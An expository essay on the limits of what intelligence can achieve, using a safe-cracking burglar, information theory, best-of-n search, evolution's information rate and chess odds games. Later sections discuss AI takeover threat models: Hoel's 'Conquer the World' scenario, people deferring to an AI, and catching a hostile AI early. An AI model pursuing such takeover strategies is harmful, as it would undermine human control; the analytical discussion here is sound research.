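# Limits on what intelligence can optimise: options, evidence and computation

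## Three different limits on a reasoner

A reasoner is anything that chooses its actions based on what it observes, such as a person, a company, a computer program, or a hypothetical mind far more capable than any of these. However intelligent it is, it cannot get a better result than its best available action would give, learn more about the world than its observations contain, or work out answers that require more time or machinery than it has. Decision theory, information theory and the theory of computation study these limits separately. People who argue about how far a very capable mind could outdo human beings draw on all three, and can easily confuse them.

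A burglar in front of a safe faces all three limits. The safe has a four-digit code, so there are 10,000 possibilities, and it holds $2,000. He has no drill and cannot carry the safe away.

A brilliant burglar and a dull one who both open the safe leave with the same 2,000 dollars, because that is all it contains. More generally, a reasoner's *option set* is all the actions or plans open to it in a given situation, whether or not it has thought of them. However well it chooses, it can do no better than the best option in that set.

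What the burglar has seen limits what he can know about the code. If he has seen only the door, his first attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If he once watched the owner from across the room and saw that the last digit was 7, a thousand codes remain and his chance is 1 in 1,000. He can't work out the other three digits from the 7, however hard he thinks.

Now suppose the lock takes a 40-digit code, and the owner has printed a scrambled version of the code on the door. The scrambling follows a public recipe that is easy to run forwards and gives every code a different result. (Cryptographers design such recipes, and a later section explains how they work.) Only one code produces the string on the door, so the burglar has enough information to identify it. He can check any guess by scrambling it and comparing the result with the string. But there are $10^{40}$ possible codes, and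 a machine that checks a billion of them a second would need about $3 \times 10^{23}$ years to try them all. Unless he knows a shortcut for running the recipe backwards, he has no practical way to find the code. With a four-digit code, the same machine would finish in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

### Bits, priors and entropy

The burglar lacks information, which is usually measured in *bits*. The unit comes from Shannon (1948), *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. A switch with two positions stores one bit. Ten switches have $2^{10}$ joint positions and store ten bits. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities. A decimal digit holds $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, and a four-digit code holds about 13.3.

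Possibilities are often not equally likely, so the count has to reflect the burglar's *prior*, the probability he gives each hypothesis before making an observation. A burglar who knows nothing about the owner gives each code a probability of 1 in 10,000. A second burglar may think there is a 50% chance that the owner used a birthday, written as day and month. He then divides half of his probability evenly among the 366 birthdays, giving each 1 in 732, and the other half among the remaining 9,634 codes, giving each about 1 in 19,000.

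*Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a random quantity, in bits. For a quantity $X$ whose possible values have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is

$$H(X) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Each value contributes its surprise, $\log_2(1/p_i)$, weighted by its probability. For the ignorant burglar, every code has the same surprise and the entropy is 13.29 bits, while for the one who suspects a birthday it is about 11.87 bits. If his hunch about people's habits is sound, it reduces the entropy by about 1.4 bits before he has looked at anything.

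Shannon showed that only a formula of this form, up to the choice of unit, meets three requirements. It must vary smoothly with the probabilities and grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. Splitting one choice into two successive choices must also leave the total unchanged, when the later choice is weighted by how often it arises. In the birthday example, there is an even chance that the code is a birthday, so learning whether it is gives 1 bit. If it is, 366 codes remain (8.52 bits), and if not, 9,634 remain (13.23 bits). Adding 1 bit to half of each figure again gives 11.87 bits. Shannon did not rely on this derivation and thought that the real justification for the definition lay in its consequences.

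### What an observation is worth

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, explains it with a bad telephone line. Alice sends letters, Bob mishears some of them, and the information he gains is the uncertainty about Alice's letter before he hears anything, less the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In symbols,

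$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$, the conditional entropy, is what remains on average once $Y$ is known.

For the ignorant burglar, a glimpse of the last digit reduces the entropy of the code from 13.29 bits to 9.97, so the mutual information between glimpse and code is 3.32 bits. Trying a code is also an observation. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the door opens and he learns all 13.29 bits. Otherwise, he rules out only one of the 10,000 codes. On average, he learns about 0.0015 bits per try.

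These are averages, and a particular observation can leave a reasoner less certain than before. If the burglar who suspects a birthday learns that the code is not one, his entropy rises from 11.87 bits to 13.23, whereas learning that it is one would lower his entropy to 8.52. The average of the two results is 10.87 bits, exactly one bit below his starting entropy. Shannon proved in general that knowing one quantity never raises the average uncertainty about another, and lowers it unless the two are independent.

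Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of either the observation or what the observer is trying to learn about. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) states this as "Information learnt is at most the uncertainty". Observing one decimal digit has ten possible results, so on average it gives at most 3.32 bits about anything, however clever the observer is.

By the same measure, the string on the door of the 40-digit safe is a perfect observation. Only one code fits the string, so it removes all of the code's entropy, about 132.9 bits, but the burglar still cannot open the door.

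### Ceilings and headroom

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask whether there are "ceilings" on what intelligence can do, and how much "headroom" lies above human beings. In this report, the *ceiling* on a task is the best performance any reasoner could reach with the options, evidence and resources available. *Headroom* is the gap between present performance, usually human, and that ceiling.

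Suppose that the four-digit safe locks permanently after three wrong codes, and that the burglar has seen that the final digit is 7. The best he can do is try three different codes ending in 7, which succeeds 3 times in 1,000 and earns him $6 on average. That is the ceiling for anyone with the same evidence and the same three tries. A careless burglar who forgets about the 7 succeeds 3 times in 10,000 and averages $0.60, so he has $5.40 of headroom, while a careful burglar has none.

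Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why the headroom above human performance might be small. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Their example is tic-tac-toe, where attentive players always draw, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. Or a task may be so hard that even a superintelligence cannot do it well, which they call a "low ceiling". Their essay is about low ceilings, especially in forecasting chaotic systems such as the weather. They chose prediction because they would expect a superintelligence to have an unusually large advantage there.

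A low ceiling is different from small headroom. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong objects that the essay merges the two claims, since a mind can fall well short of omniscience and still have ample room above human beings. His example is an AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at a hundred times human speed. The same distinction applies to the safe. A ceiling of 3 in 1,000 is far from certainty and only a fraction of a percentage point above the careless burglar's chance, but it is ten times that chance.

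### What "no amount of intelligence" can mean

"No amount of intelligence can do X" may mean that X is logically impossible because it contradicts the description of the situation. For example, nobody can take 3,000 dollars out of a safe that holds 2,000, or force a win at tic-tac-toe against an opponent who makes no mistakes.

It may mean that X is impossible on the evidence given. When the burglar has seen only the final 7, no method of choosing gives his first attempt a better chance than 1 in 1,000. He is still able to dial the right four digits, and may do so by luck. Claims of this kind should include such a number, along with what the reasoner has observed and what it believed beforehand.

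Or it may mean that X is impossible within a feasible time. The evidence determines the answer and a procedure exists for finding it, but no machinery the reasoner could have would last long enough to finish. The 40-digit code is an example, if there is no shortcut.

More data, more options and more computing power affect these claims differently.

| Why X cannot happen | More data | More options | More computing power |
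|---|---|---|---|
| X is logically impossible | No help | Only by changing the situation, as a second safe would | No help |
| X is impossible on the evidence | Can make X possible: a glimpse of the other three digits | Helps if a new action brings in data (asking the owner) or makes the code unnecessary (a drill) | No help |
| X is impossible within feasible time | Helps if it shortens the work | Helps if a new action avoids the computation (again, a drill) | Can make X possible, if the increase is large enough |

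For the bottom row, suppose the burglar finds a note with the first 30 of the 40 digits. Ten billion codes remain, and his machine can try them all in ten seconds. The note saves him work but adds no information in the sense defined above, since the string on the door already fixed the code. A faster machine would help him much less. Without the note, even one a million times as fast would need about $3 \times 10^{17}$ years, some twenty million times the age of the universe.

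Cryptography has long distinguished limits of evidence from limits of time. Shannon (1945) separated "theoretical secrecy" from "practical secrecy" in a classified report. Theoretical secrecy concerns whether an enemy with unlimited time could solve a cipher, and how much text the enemy would have to intercept before only one solution fitted. Practical secrecy concerns how to make a cipher hard to solve even when a solution is possible in theory. The public version appeared as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949).

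### The reasoner with unlimited computation

Imagining a reasoner with unlimited computation helps separate the limits in an argument. This reasoner immediately and correctly draws every conclusion that follows from its prior and its observations, but it has the same available actions and observations as the burglar. Heninger and Johnson describe a similar superintelligence, which has as much computing power and memory as one likes but must obey the laws of physics.

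Such a reasoner can open the 40-digit safe at the first attempt by scrambling all $10^{40}$ codes and finding the one whose scrambled form matches the string on the door. At the four-digit safe, with three tries and a glimpse of a 7, it succeeds 3 times in 1,000, the same as the careful burglar. Whichever safe it opens, it gets 2,000 dollars.

Shannon's quantities describe how much this reasoner can learn from an observation, and they can badly overstate how much anyone else can learn from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, yet someone who cannot decrypt them learns next to nothing. Their alternative measure depends on the set of prediction rules an agent can use. The agent's uncertainty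 is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the set achieves, and the usable information in an observation is how much that uncertainty falls when the agent can see the observation. The measure reduces to Shannon's when the set contains every possible rule. When the set is restricted, computation can create usable information, whereas the *data processing inequality* in Shannon's theory guarantees that no operation on data increases its mutual information with anything else. Unscrambling the string on the door therefore adds nothing to the mutual information, which was already complete, but it raises the burglar's usable information from about zero to 132.9 bits.

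*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) proves a theorem about how wide the gap can get. Suppose a random string of $n$ bits is scrambled with a one-way permutation, a reversible shuffling of all $n$-bit strings that is easy to carry out but infeasible to undo. The string and its scrambled form both carry $n$ bits about the string, and a reasoner with unlimited computation could use either equally well. Suppose the task is to tell whether the number of ones at some randomly chosen positions in the original string is odd or even. This takes a number of steps roughly proportional to $n$ given the original string, but given only the scrambled form, no method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of $n$ does appreciably better than random guessing. The result assumes that one-way permutations exist, which nobody has proved. It also describes what happens as $n$ grows,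 so by itself it does not determine how long a code has to be.

If the reasoner with unlimited computation cannot do something, no lesser reasoner in the same position can do it either. Heninger and Johnson rely on this inference when they study such an extreme case. The reverse does not follow. The unlimited reasoner would open the 40-digit safe at once, but we can't infer from this whether any machine that people could build would ever open it.

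This reasoner is also weaker than the intelligence Laplace (1814) imagined in a passage that Heninger and Johnson quote. Laplace's intelligence could analyse everything and knew, for one instant, every force in nature and the position of every body, so nothing would be uncertain to it. It had unlimited evidence as well as unlimited computation, whereas the reasoner described here has to find the code from whatever it can see of the door.

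## Choosing from a bounded set of options

The burglar's safe holds 2,000 dollars, so no burglar can take more than that from it. The same reasoning applies to any agent with a fixed option set:

1. An agent's result is at most the value of the best option in its set.
2. Intelligence helps the agent find that option.
3. Once the agent has found it, more intelligence adds nothing.

If all three premises hold for a task, there is a level of intelligence beyond which every agent does equally well at it.

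If an agent must choose from a set $A$, and option $a$ has value $u(a)$, no choice yields more than $\max_{a \in A} u(a)$. Picking at random among several options doesn't help, because an average of values can't exceed the largest of them. When an option has an uncertain outcome, $u(a)$ is its average value given what the agent knows. The agent can then beat the maximum in one lucky trial, but not on average.

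The second premise covers both thinking of options and judging them. The third holds only if intelligence does nothing else, because an agent that could also add options to the set might raise the maximum. Whether real situations allow this is a separate question.

Tic-tac-toe satisfies all three premises. A game lasts at most nine moves, so a patient person can work backwards from every finished board and label each position a win, a loss or a draw under best play. The empty board is a draw. A person who has memorised the safe replies can therefore draw against any opponent who can only make legal moves, including one with unlimited computation.

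The best result a player can achieve in a game depends on the opponent as well as the rules. In noughts and crosses, opening in a corner or in the centre leads to a draw if both sides play perfectly, but a fallible opponent can lose. After a corner opening, the centre is the only safe reply, so an opponent who replies at random reaches a lost position seven times in eight. After a centre opening, only four of the eight replies lose. A player who knows this will win more often against beginners by opening in a corner.

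### Bits of optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a way to measure how well an agent has chosen. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and asks how likely an undirected choice would be to do at least as well as the agent did. The smaller that probability, the more *bits of optimisation* the outcome represents:

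$$\text{bits of optimisation} = -\log_2 P(\text{outcome at least as good as the one achieved}).$$

For example, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. A random choice does at least as well with probability 2/8, so the agent scores 2 bits of optimisation. The best outcome would score 3 bits.

With $N$ equally likely outcomes, no choice can score more than $\log_2 N$ bits. The outcome achieved is always "at least as good" as itself, so the probability in the formula is at least $1/N$. A score of 20 bits requires at least $2^{20}$ (about a million) equally likely outcomes.

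Opening the four-digit safe scores 13.29 bits, whether the burglar knows the code or guesses it. To separate skill from luck, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also scores an action by the average bits of the outcomes it might produce. A burglar who knows only that the last digit is 7 and has one try succeeds 1 time in 1,000. Failure scores zero, so his attempt averages about 0.013 bits. A burglar who knows the code averages 13.29 bits.

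The score depends heavily on the *baseline*, the distribution of outcomes that an undirected choice would give. If both players at tic-tac-toe move at random, the first wins about 58% of games and the second about 29%. With that baseline, a win scores 0.77 bits for the first player and 1.80 for the second. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines someone who wants a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A baseline that treats all states of the world alike gives the same score in both places. A baseline that reflects the surroundings would fix this, but the commenter argues that finding one requires already knowing how hard each goal is, which is roughly what the measure was meant to calculate. Yudkowsky accepts that his measure is relative to a baseline and says that exact values can't be obtained for most real problems.

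The score also does not reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Among three outcomes, the second best gets the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A score could account for this difference by using utilities, numbers that represent how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Because utilities have no natural zero or unit, doubling all of them or adding 100 to each leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so it should leave the score unchanged too.

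*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers two repairs and rejects both. The first measures utility from the worst outcome, and scores an outcome by the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 9 and 10. The best supplies 10/19 of the total and scores 0.93 bits. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits, although nothing that can happen has changed. The second repair uses John Wentworth's result that maximising expected utility can be translated into minimising the expected length of a coded message. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utility, so doubling every utility doubles the difference in bits.

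Early readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the formula ignores the number of trials in a search. A burglar who opens the safe after dialing 9,000 codes gets the same 13.29 bits as one who opens it on the first try.

### Returns to search

Suppose an agent draws options at random, can tell which is best, and keeps it. The benefit of further draws depends on how the options' values are distributed. The table gives the expected value of the best draw for three distributions. For the normal distribution, values are measured in standard deviations above the mean. The uniform distribution runs from 0 to 1. In the heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that an option is worth more than $x$ is $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1.

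| Draws | Normal | Uniform | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.909 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.990 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.999 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.999999 | 1,772 |

If option values are normally distributed, an agent that picks the best of 100 random draws will on average get one 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. It needs about two million draws to get twice as far.

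A short proof shows why the gains slow down so much. Let $M$ be the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $t$ be any positive number. Then

$$e^{t\,E[M]} \le E\left[e^{tM}\right] \le n\,E\left[e^{tX}\right] = n\,e^{t^2/2},$$

where $X$ is a single draw. The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of $n$ positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms gives $E[M] \le (\ln n)/t + t/2$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$, so

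$$E[M] \le \sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

For a million draws, the bound is 5.26 and the true value is 4.86. The same method shows that returns grow no faster than $\ln n$ for any distribution where $E[e^{tX}]$ is finite for some positive $t$.

Heavy-tailed distributions do not meet that condition. In the table's example, a hundred times as many draws make the best one ten times as good, and this continues for as long as the tail does. Uniform options have an upper limit of 1, so after 100 draws the agent has on average only 0.01 left to gain. The maximum-of-a-set argument shows that such a limit exists whenever the option set has a best member, but not how far away it is. An agent still far from the limit may see returns like those in either of the other columns.

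These figures also assume that the agent judges options perfectly. If it picks by an estimate that has a correlation of 0.5 with true value, and both are normally distributed, its average gain is half as large. The best-looking of 1,000 options then lies on average 1.62 standard deviations above the mean, barely better than a perfect judge gets from 10, so improving the agent's judgement can help far more than searching more options.

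### The information cost of taking the best of n

Keeping the best of $n$ draws changes the distribution of outcomes. In information theory, the usual measure of the size of that change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, then averages these over the new distribution. It is zero when the distribution hasn't changed.

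To calculate it, replace each option's value by its rank $u$, the fraction of the distribution that lies below it. One draw has a rank spread evenly between 0 and 1, with density 1. The best of $n$ draws ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

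since the last integral equals $-1/n$. The result is in *nats*, units based on natural logarithms, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. For $n = 16$ it is 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits.

Taking the best of 16 random draws amounts to less than 4 bits of optimisation, even though it takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits to say which draw won. A procedure would reach 4 bits if it always landed in the top sixteenth of the distribution, with an equal chance of landing anywhere in it, but the best of 16 draws lands there only 64% of the time.

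People who build language models use this formula because a simple way to improve a model's answers is to have it write $n$ of them, score each one and keep the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which several papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. With ten draws the formula gives 2.02 bits, but the true divergence is 0.99 bits and can never exceed 1, however many draws one takes, because once the search has found the good answer, further draws cannot improve on it. The formula is close to exact when each answer is so unlikely that the $n$ draws rarely include the same one twice.

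*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound from the data processing inequality. Mapping ranks to answers can merge several ranks into one answer, which cannot increase the divergence.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $n$ draws beats a fresh draw at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. If there are no ties, each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins with probability $1/(n+1)$. The best of 16 therefore wins about 94% of the time, and the best of 1,000 wins 99.9% of the time. After the first few dozen draws, the win rate can rise very little, even if the options selected are still getting better.

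### Building on parts already found

Drawing complete options at random is a crude way to search. A planner can instead look ahead step by step, but the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With two choices at each step, every extra step doubles the work. If each step adds about the same value, value again grows with the logarithm of computation. Good rules for discarding bad branches slow the growth in work, though it usually remains exponential.

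Reasoning can avoid this pattern when it builds on parts already found. Suppose a proof has 40 steps with two choices at each, so there are $2^{40}$ candidate proofs, about a trillion. If the proof divides into four lemmas of ten steps each, and a mathematician can recognise each lemma when she has found it, she needs to search at most $4 \times 2^{10} = 4{,}096$ candidates. She can then use each lemma as a single step in later proofs, which shortens those searches.

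The same thing happens with the normal distribution. Suppose a design has ten parts whose values add up, and each value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Drawing 1,000 complete designs uses 10,000 parts and gives a best total of about 10.2 above the average. If the designer can judge the parts separately, she can take the best of 1,000 for each position and reach 32.4 above the average with the same number of parts. She would need to draw about $10^{24}$ complete designs to do that well.

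This works only if the designer can judge the parts before the whole is finished, and if a good part remains good when combined with the others. When every part must fit all the rest, she must go back to testing whole designs. Even when both conditions hold, she can do no better than the best possible design.

### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection produces good designs without planning, and researchers have tried to work out how much information it can add to a species in each generation. The amount depends largely on whether the benefits of good parts can add up.

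In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky gives a simple version of the limit. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection keeps one in eight, which is 3 bits. He later added that simulations had failed to match his result. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* traces the 3-bit calculation to a 1995 paper by Robert Worden and notes that Worden's limit applies to the whole species, so couples cannot each contribute 3 bits.

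In *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, Worden (2022) restates and defends his 1995 argument that, when each pair has $N$ offspring, the information in a species' visible traits grows in the long run by at most about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation. He measures this information by how narrowly selection has fixed those traits. A species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit.

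Worden expects real rates to be much lower. He imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and gives its owner 20% more offspring. All 40 bits would appear together by chance in about one individual in a trillion, so he assumes the organ evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each giving a 2% advantage. Each 4-bit change is present by chance in one individual in 16 and takes roughly 130 generations to spread to half the population. The organ therefore takes about 1,300 generations to evolve, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

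The physicist David MacKay reached a far higher figure. In the model of MacKay (2002), a genome has $G$ positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the fitter half survives. Suppose both parents have a fraction $f$ of good positions, scattered independently. About $f^2G$ positions are good in both, and the child inherits all of those. Another $2f(1-f)G$ are good in only one parent, and each of these is a coin flip for the child. The children therefore match their parents' fitness on average, but vary around it with a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt{G}$. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by a fixed fraction of that spread. After allowing for differences among the parents, MacKay gets a gain of

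$$0.62\sqrt{f(1-f)G}$$

good positions per generation. With mutation alone, the gain is at most about one.

For a random genome of 10,000 positions, the formula gives a gain of 31 good positions in the first generation. Worden's limit for the same population, with four offspring per pair, is 1 bit. The choice of measure explains only part of this gap. Gaining 31 good positions raises the chance that any one position is good from 50% to 50.3%. In Shannon's measure, that is about 0.28 bits over the whole genome if the positions are independent. But in MacKay's model every position is good after about 250 generations, if the good positions stay well mixed throughout, which he calls a reckless assumption. Selection has then specified 10,000 bits, an average of 40 per generation, which is still well above Worden's limit.

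The rest comes from the assumption that fitness is the sum of each position's contribution. Sex lets good positions from two parents come together in one child, much as the designer combined the best parts. Worden calls additive fitness absurd for real organisms. A protein's action depends on how its whole sequence folds, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. MacKay tested a case with interactions, in which positions came in pairs and a pair added to fitness only if exactly one of its members was switched on. At first, the sexual population did worse than the asexual one because mixing genomes broke up good pairs, but it eventually became fitter because it was better at removing harmful mutations. Sex can therefore still help when genes interact in pairs, but such interactions are much simpler than those in protein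 folding.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound on how much information a population can gain per generation. They measure information by how far selection shifts the outcomes of evolution from what chance alone would produce. The bound is the population's size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies within it, doubled when selection acts on both parents. If only the fitter half breeds, the variation measure is 1 bit, so the bound for a sexual population of 100 is 200 bits per generation.

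They also explain why the early limits were so much lower. If only carriers of one gene variant may breed, the variant takes over in a single generation, but selection gains just one bit for each bit of fitness variation it uses. Much of that variation is spent on making the change fast. Weak selection shifts the odds slightly and leaves much of the change to chance, and in a population of size $N$ it can gain up to $N$ bits for each bit of fitness variation. Worden's limit came from a model without chance, so it didn't account for this possibility.

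In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, weak selection on 1,000 gene positions kept each one 0.088 bits away from randomness and kept a visible trait they jointly shaped 88 bits away from what chance would give. The trait was additive, as in MacKay's model. Hledík and colleagues cite genetic surveys showing that traits shaped by many small effects are common, so the additive case is relevant to real species, although Worden is right that many biological parts don't combine this way. For humans, they calculate that their bound would let selection specify a tenth of the genome in about a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and inefficient, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

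## Whether real situations have bounded options

We can work out the best result an agent could achieve only if we know its options. In tic-tac-toe, we know them all. In the safe example, we limited them by assuming that the burglar has no drill and cannot carry the safe away. A real burglar could also threaten the owner, bribe the locksmith, or hide until the owner opens the safe.

Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich*, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions:

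1. Its strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search for all of the best ones.
2. What we know about how it works doesn't let us place absolute bounds on what can happen in it, or on which goals an agent could reach.

Yudkowsky's *Logical game* contrasts two versions of chess. In "logical" chess, the universe consists only of the board and two players, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug him, or rearrange the board while he isn't looking. Yudkowsky counts only the real-world version as rich.

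Logical chess meets the first condition, since nobody can search all its strategies, but it fails the second. For example, a player who has only a king can never give checkmate, because a king can't legally move next to the other king. That player's best possible result is a draw, and we can prove this without listing any strategies.

Yudkowsky claims that almost all real-world domains are rich, or may be for all we know, because most things in the world interact with many others. He gives logical tic-tac-toe as an example of a domain that is certainly narrow, and ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go. Engineers once used an evolutionary algorithm to arrange transistors into a clock circuit, and it produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from nearby computers. The engineers had not considered a radio as an option.

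Yudkowsky proposes at least a one in three chance that we cannot foresee all the strategies open to a superintelligence, unless its options are as narrow as those of a program that only reports which statements are provable in standard set theory. He chose this figure to be cautious and does not derive it.

### Unbounded, or bounded and unlisted

The claim that real domains are rich could mean that they have no ceiling, or that they have one but we can't work out where it is.

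The second reading is much easier to defend. Suppose the burglar may send the owner one message of 1,000 characters, typed on a keyboard with 100 symbols. There are $100^{1000} = 10^{2000}$ possible messages, which is far too many to list but still finite. At least one of them is the most likely to make the owner open the safe, so the burglar's chance of success has a maximum. That maximum might be one in a thousand or nine in ten.

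Even when there are infinitely many options, their values can be bounded. If option number $n$ is worth $1 - 1/n$, the next option is always better, but none is worth as much as 1. To show that a situation has no upper limit on value, one would need to show that the values of its options grow without limit, not just that there are infinitely many of them.

Yudkowsky's two conditions are about what we can search and what we can prove, so they support only the second reading. In a rich domain, the ceiling may be far above human performance or barely above it.

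### Hoel's case against hidden shortcuts

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that real problems seldom have solutions that are orders of magnitude better than the known ones, because of chaos, limited data and computational hardness. He thinks people haven't found such solutions because they don't exist, not because people lack intelligence. He criticises those who imagine a superintelligence as the hero of a television series, who can always think of a way out because the writers have provided one.

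Hoel adds that small asymmetries can outweigh a large difference in intelligence. If a superintelligence had to play chess with only its king and pawns, an ordinary player would beat it easily. He thinks a 30-second head start in the strategy game StarCraft would probably let great human players win consistently. He also imagines a game called "Conquer the World", in which a lone agent must defeat all of humanity. He compares it to a StarCraft match where one side begins with a single worker and the other's bases already cover the map, and concludes that no strategy would let the agent win consistently.

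These thought experiments show that some starting positions are hopeless, but not which real ones are. One of Hoel's readers objects that people might hand their decisions over to an AI because its advice is better than their own. "Conquer the World" excludes this possibility by assuming that everyone else is an opponent from the start. Predicting whether people would defer to an AI requires knowing how people behave, not just how many options exist or how rare shortcuts are.

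Hoel is right that an incomplete list of options is no evidence that a good unlisted one exists. Most of the things a burglar hasn't thought of wouldn't open the safe. Someone who believes a much better plan exists needs a separate reason, such as a similar problem where people later found one.

But if people searched poorly, their failure to find a shortcut is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a much better plan exists. If the search would have found such a plan 80% of the time, its failure lowers the chance to about 17%. If the search would have found it only 5% of the time, the chance falls to just under 49%. In a rich domain, where people can examine only a small part of what is possible, the second case may be closer to the truth.

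### Chess with missing pieces

Chess can show how much extra material makes up for a lack of skill. Players have long evened out games by giving "odds", where the stronger player starts without a certain piece. They measure strength by Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as much as the opponent does. International masters are usually rated about 2400, and grandmasters 2500 or more.

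In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, with various handicaps. titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, which gives titotal about 1 chance in 1.3 million of winning a normal game. Stockfish ran at the highest level available on the website Lichess, with one second of calculation per move.

Stockfish beat titotal in only one game in ten when it played without its queen, and in about half the games when it played without its two bishops. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal got a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to get a win. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

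When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal played safely and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30. Once both sides have exchanged their knights and bishops, the count is 27 to 18, so the lead has grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helps less because it stays in the corner for most of the opening, while the other pieces fight on nearly equal terms.

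titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that no intelligence can overcome, and that people who caught a hostile AI early might have such an advantage. titotal also warned that the experiment reveals very little about what would correspond to a queen in that conflict. The real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which favour the more intelligent side.

The experiment also tested only one engine, so it shows that the ceiling at queen odds is at least as high as Stockfish's performance. It could be much higher, because Stockfish plays as if its opponent will find the best replies. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against those replies, so little in its search favours moves that would confuse a person. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than an engine here, by setting traps that a particular opponent was likely to miss.

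### Engines trained to give odds

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on a neural network. Several people working independently of the regular Leela project took its standard engine and networks and trained new networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the method. The developers had the engine play knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human players, then adjusted the network using those games. The new version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, in games where each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move.

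The project's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) allows a closer comparison of the engine before and after this training. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara played the older version at knight odds and a 3+2 time control, winning 4 games, drawing 1 and losing 1. In December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, played the trained version at the same odds and speed, drawing 4 games and losing 6. The engine's share of the points rose from 25% to 80%. The samples are small, but other leading grandmasters who played the trained version at this speed got results similar to Liang's.

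Searching further ahead can make a chess engine worse at giving odds, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2025). A deep search finds that every move loses, so the engine picks the one that would last longest against a perfect opponent. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds engines on his own computers, therefore limited the search to 20,000 positions per move at knight odds, later raised to 30,000, and to 800 at queen odds. The legal moves are the same as in ordinary engine chess, but the developers changed how the engine estimates each move's value, which now depends on how a human is likely to reply.

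A participant in the same discussion objected that a correct search would weigh the opponent's replies by their probability, and so would not play worse as it searched deeper. Kaufman agreed, and said that nobody had yet found a better search for odds games, so the trained engines are probably still below the ceiling too.

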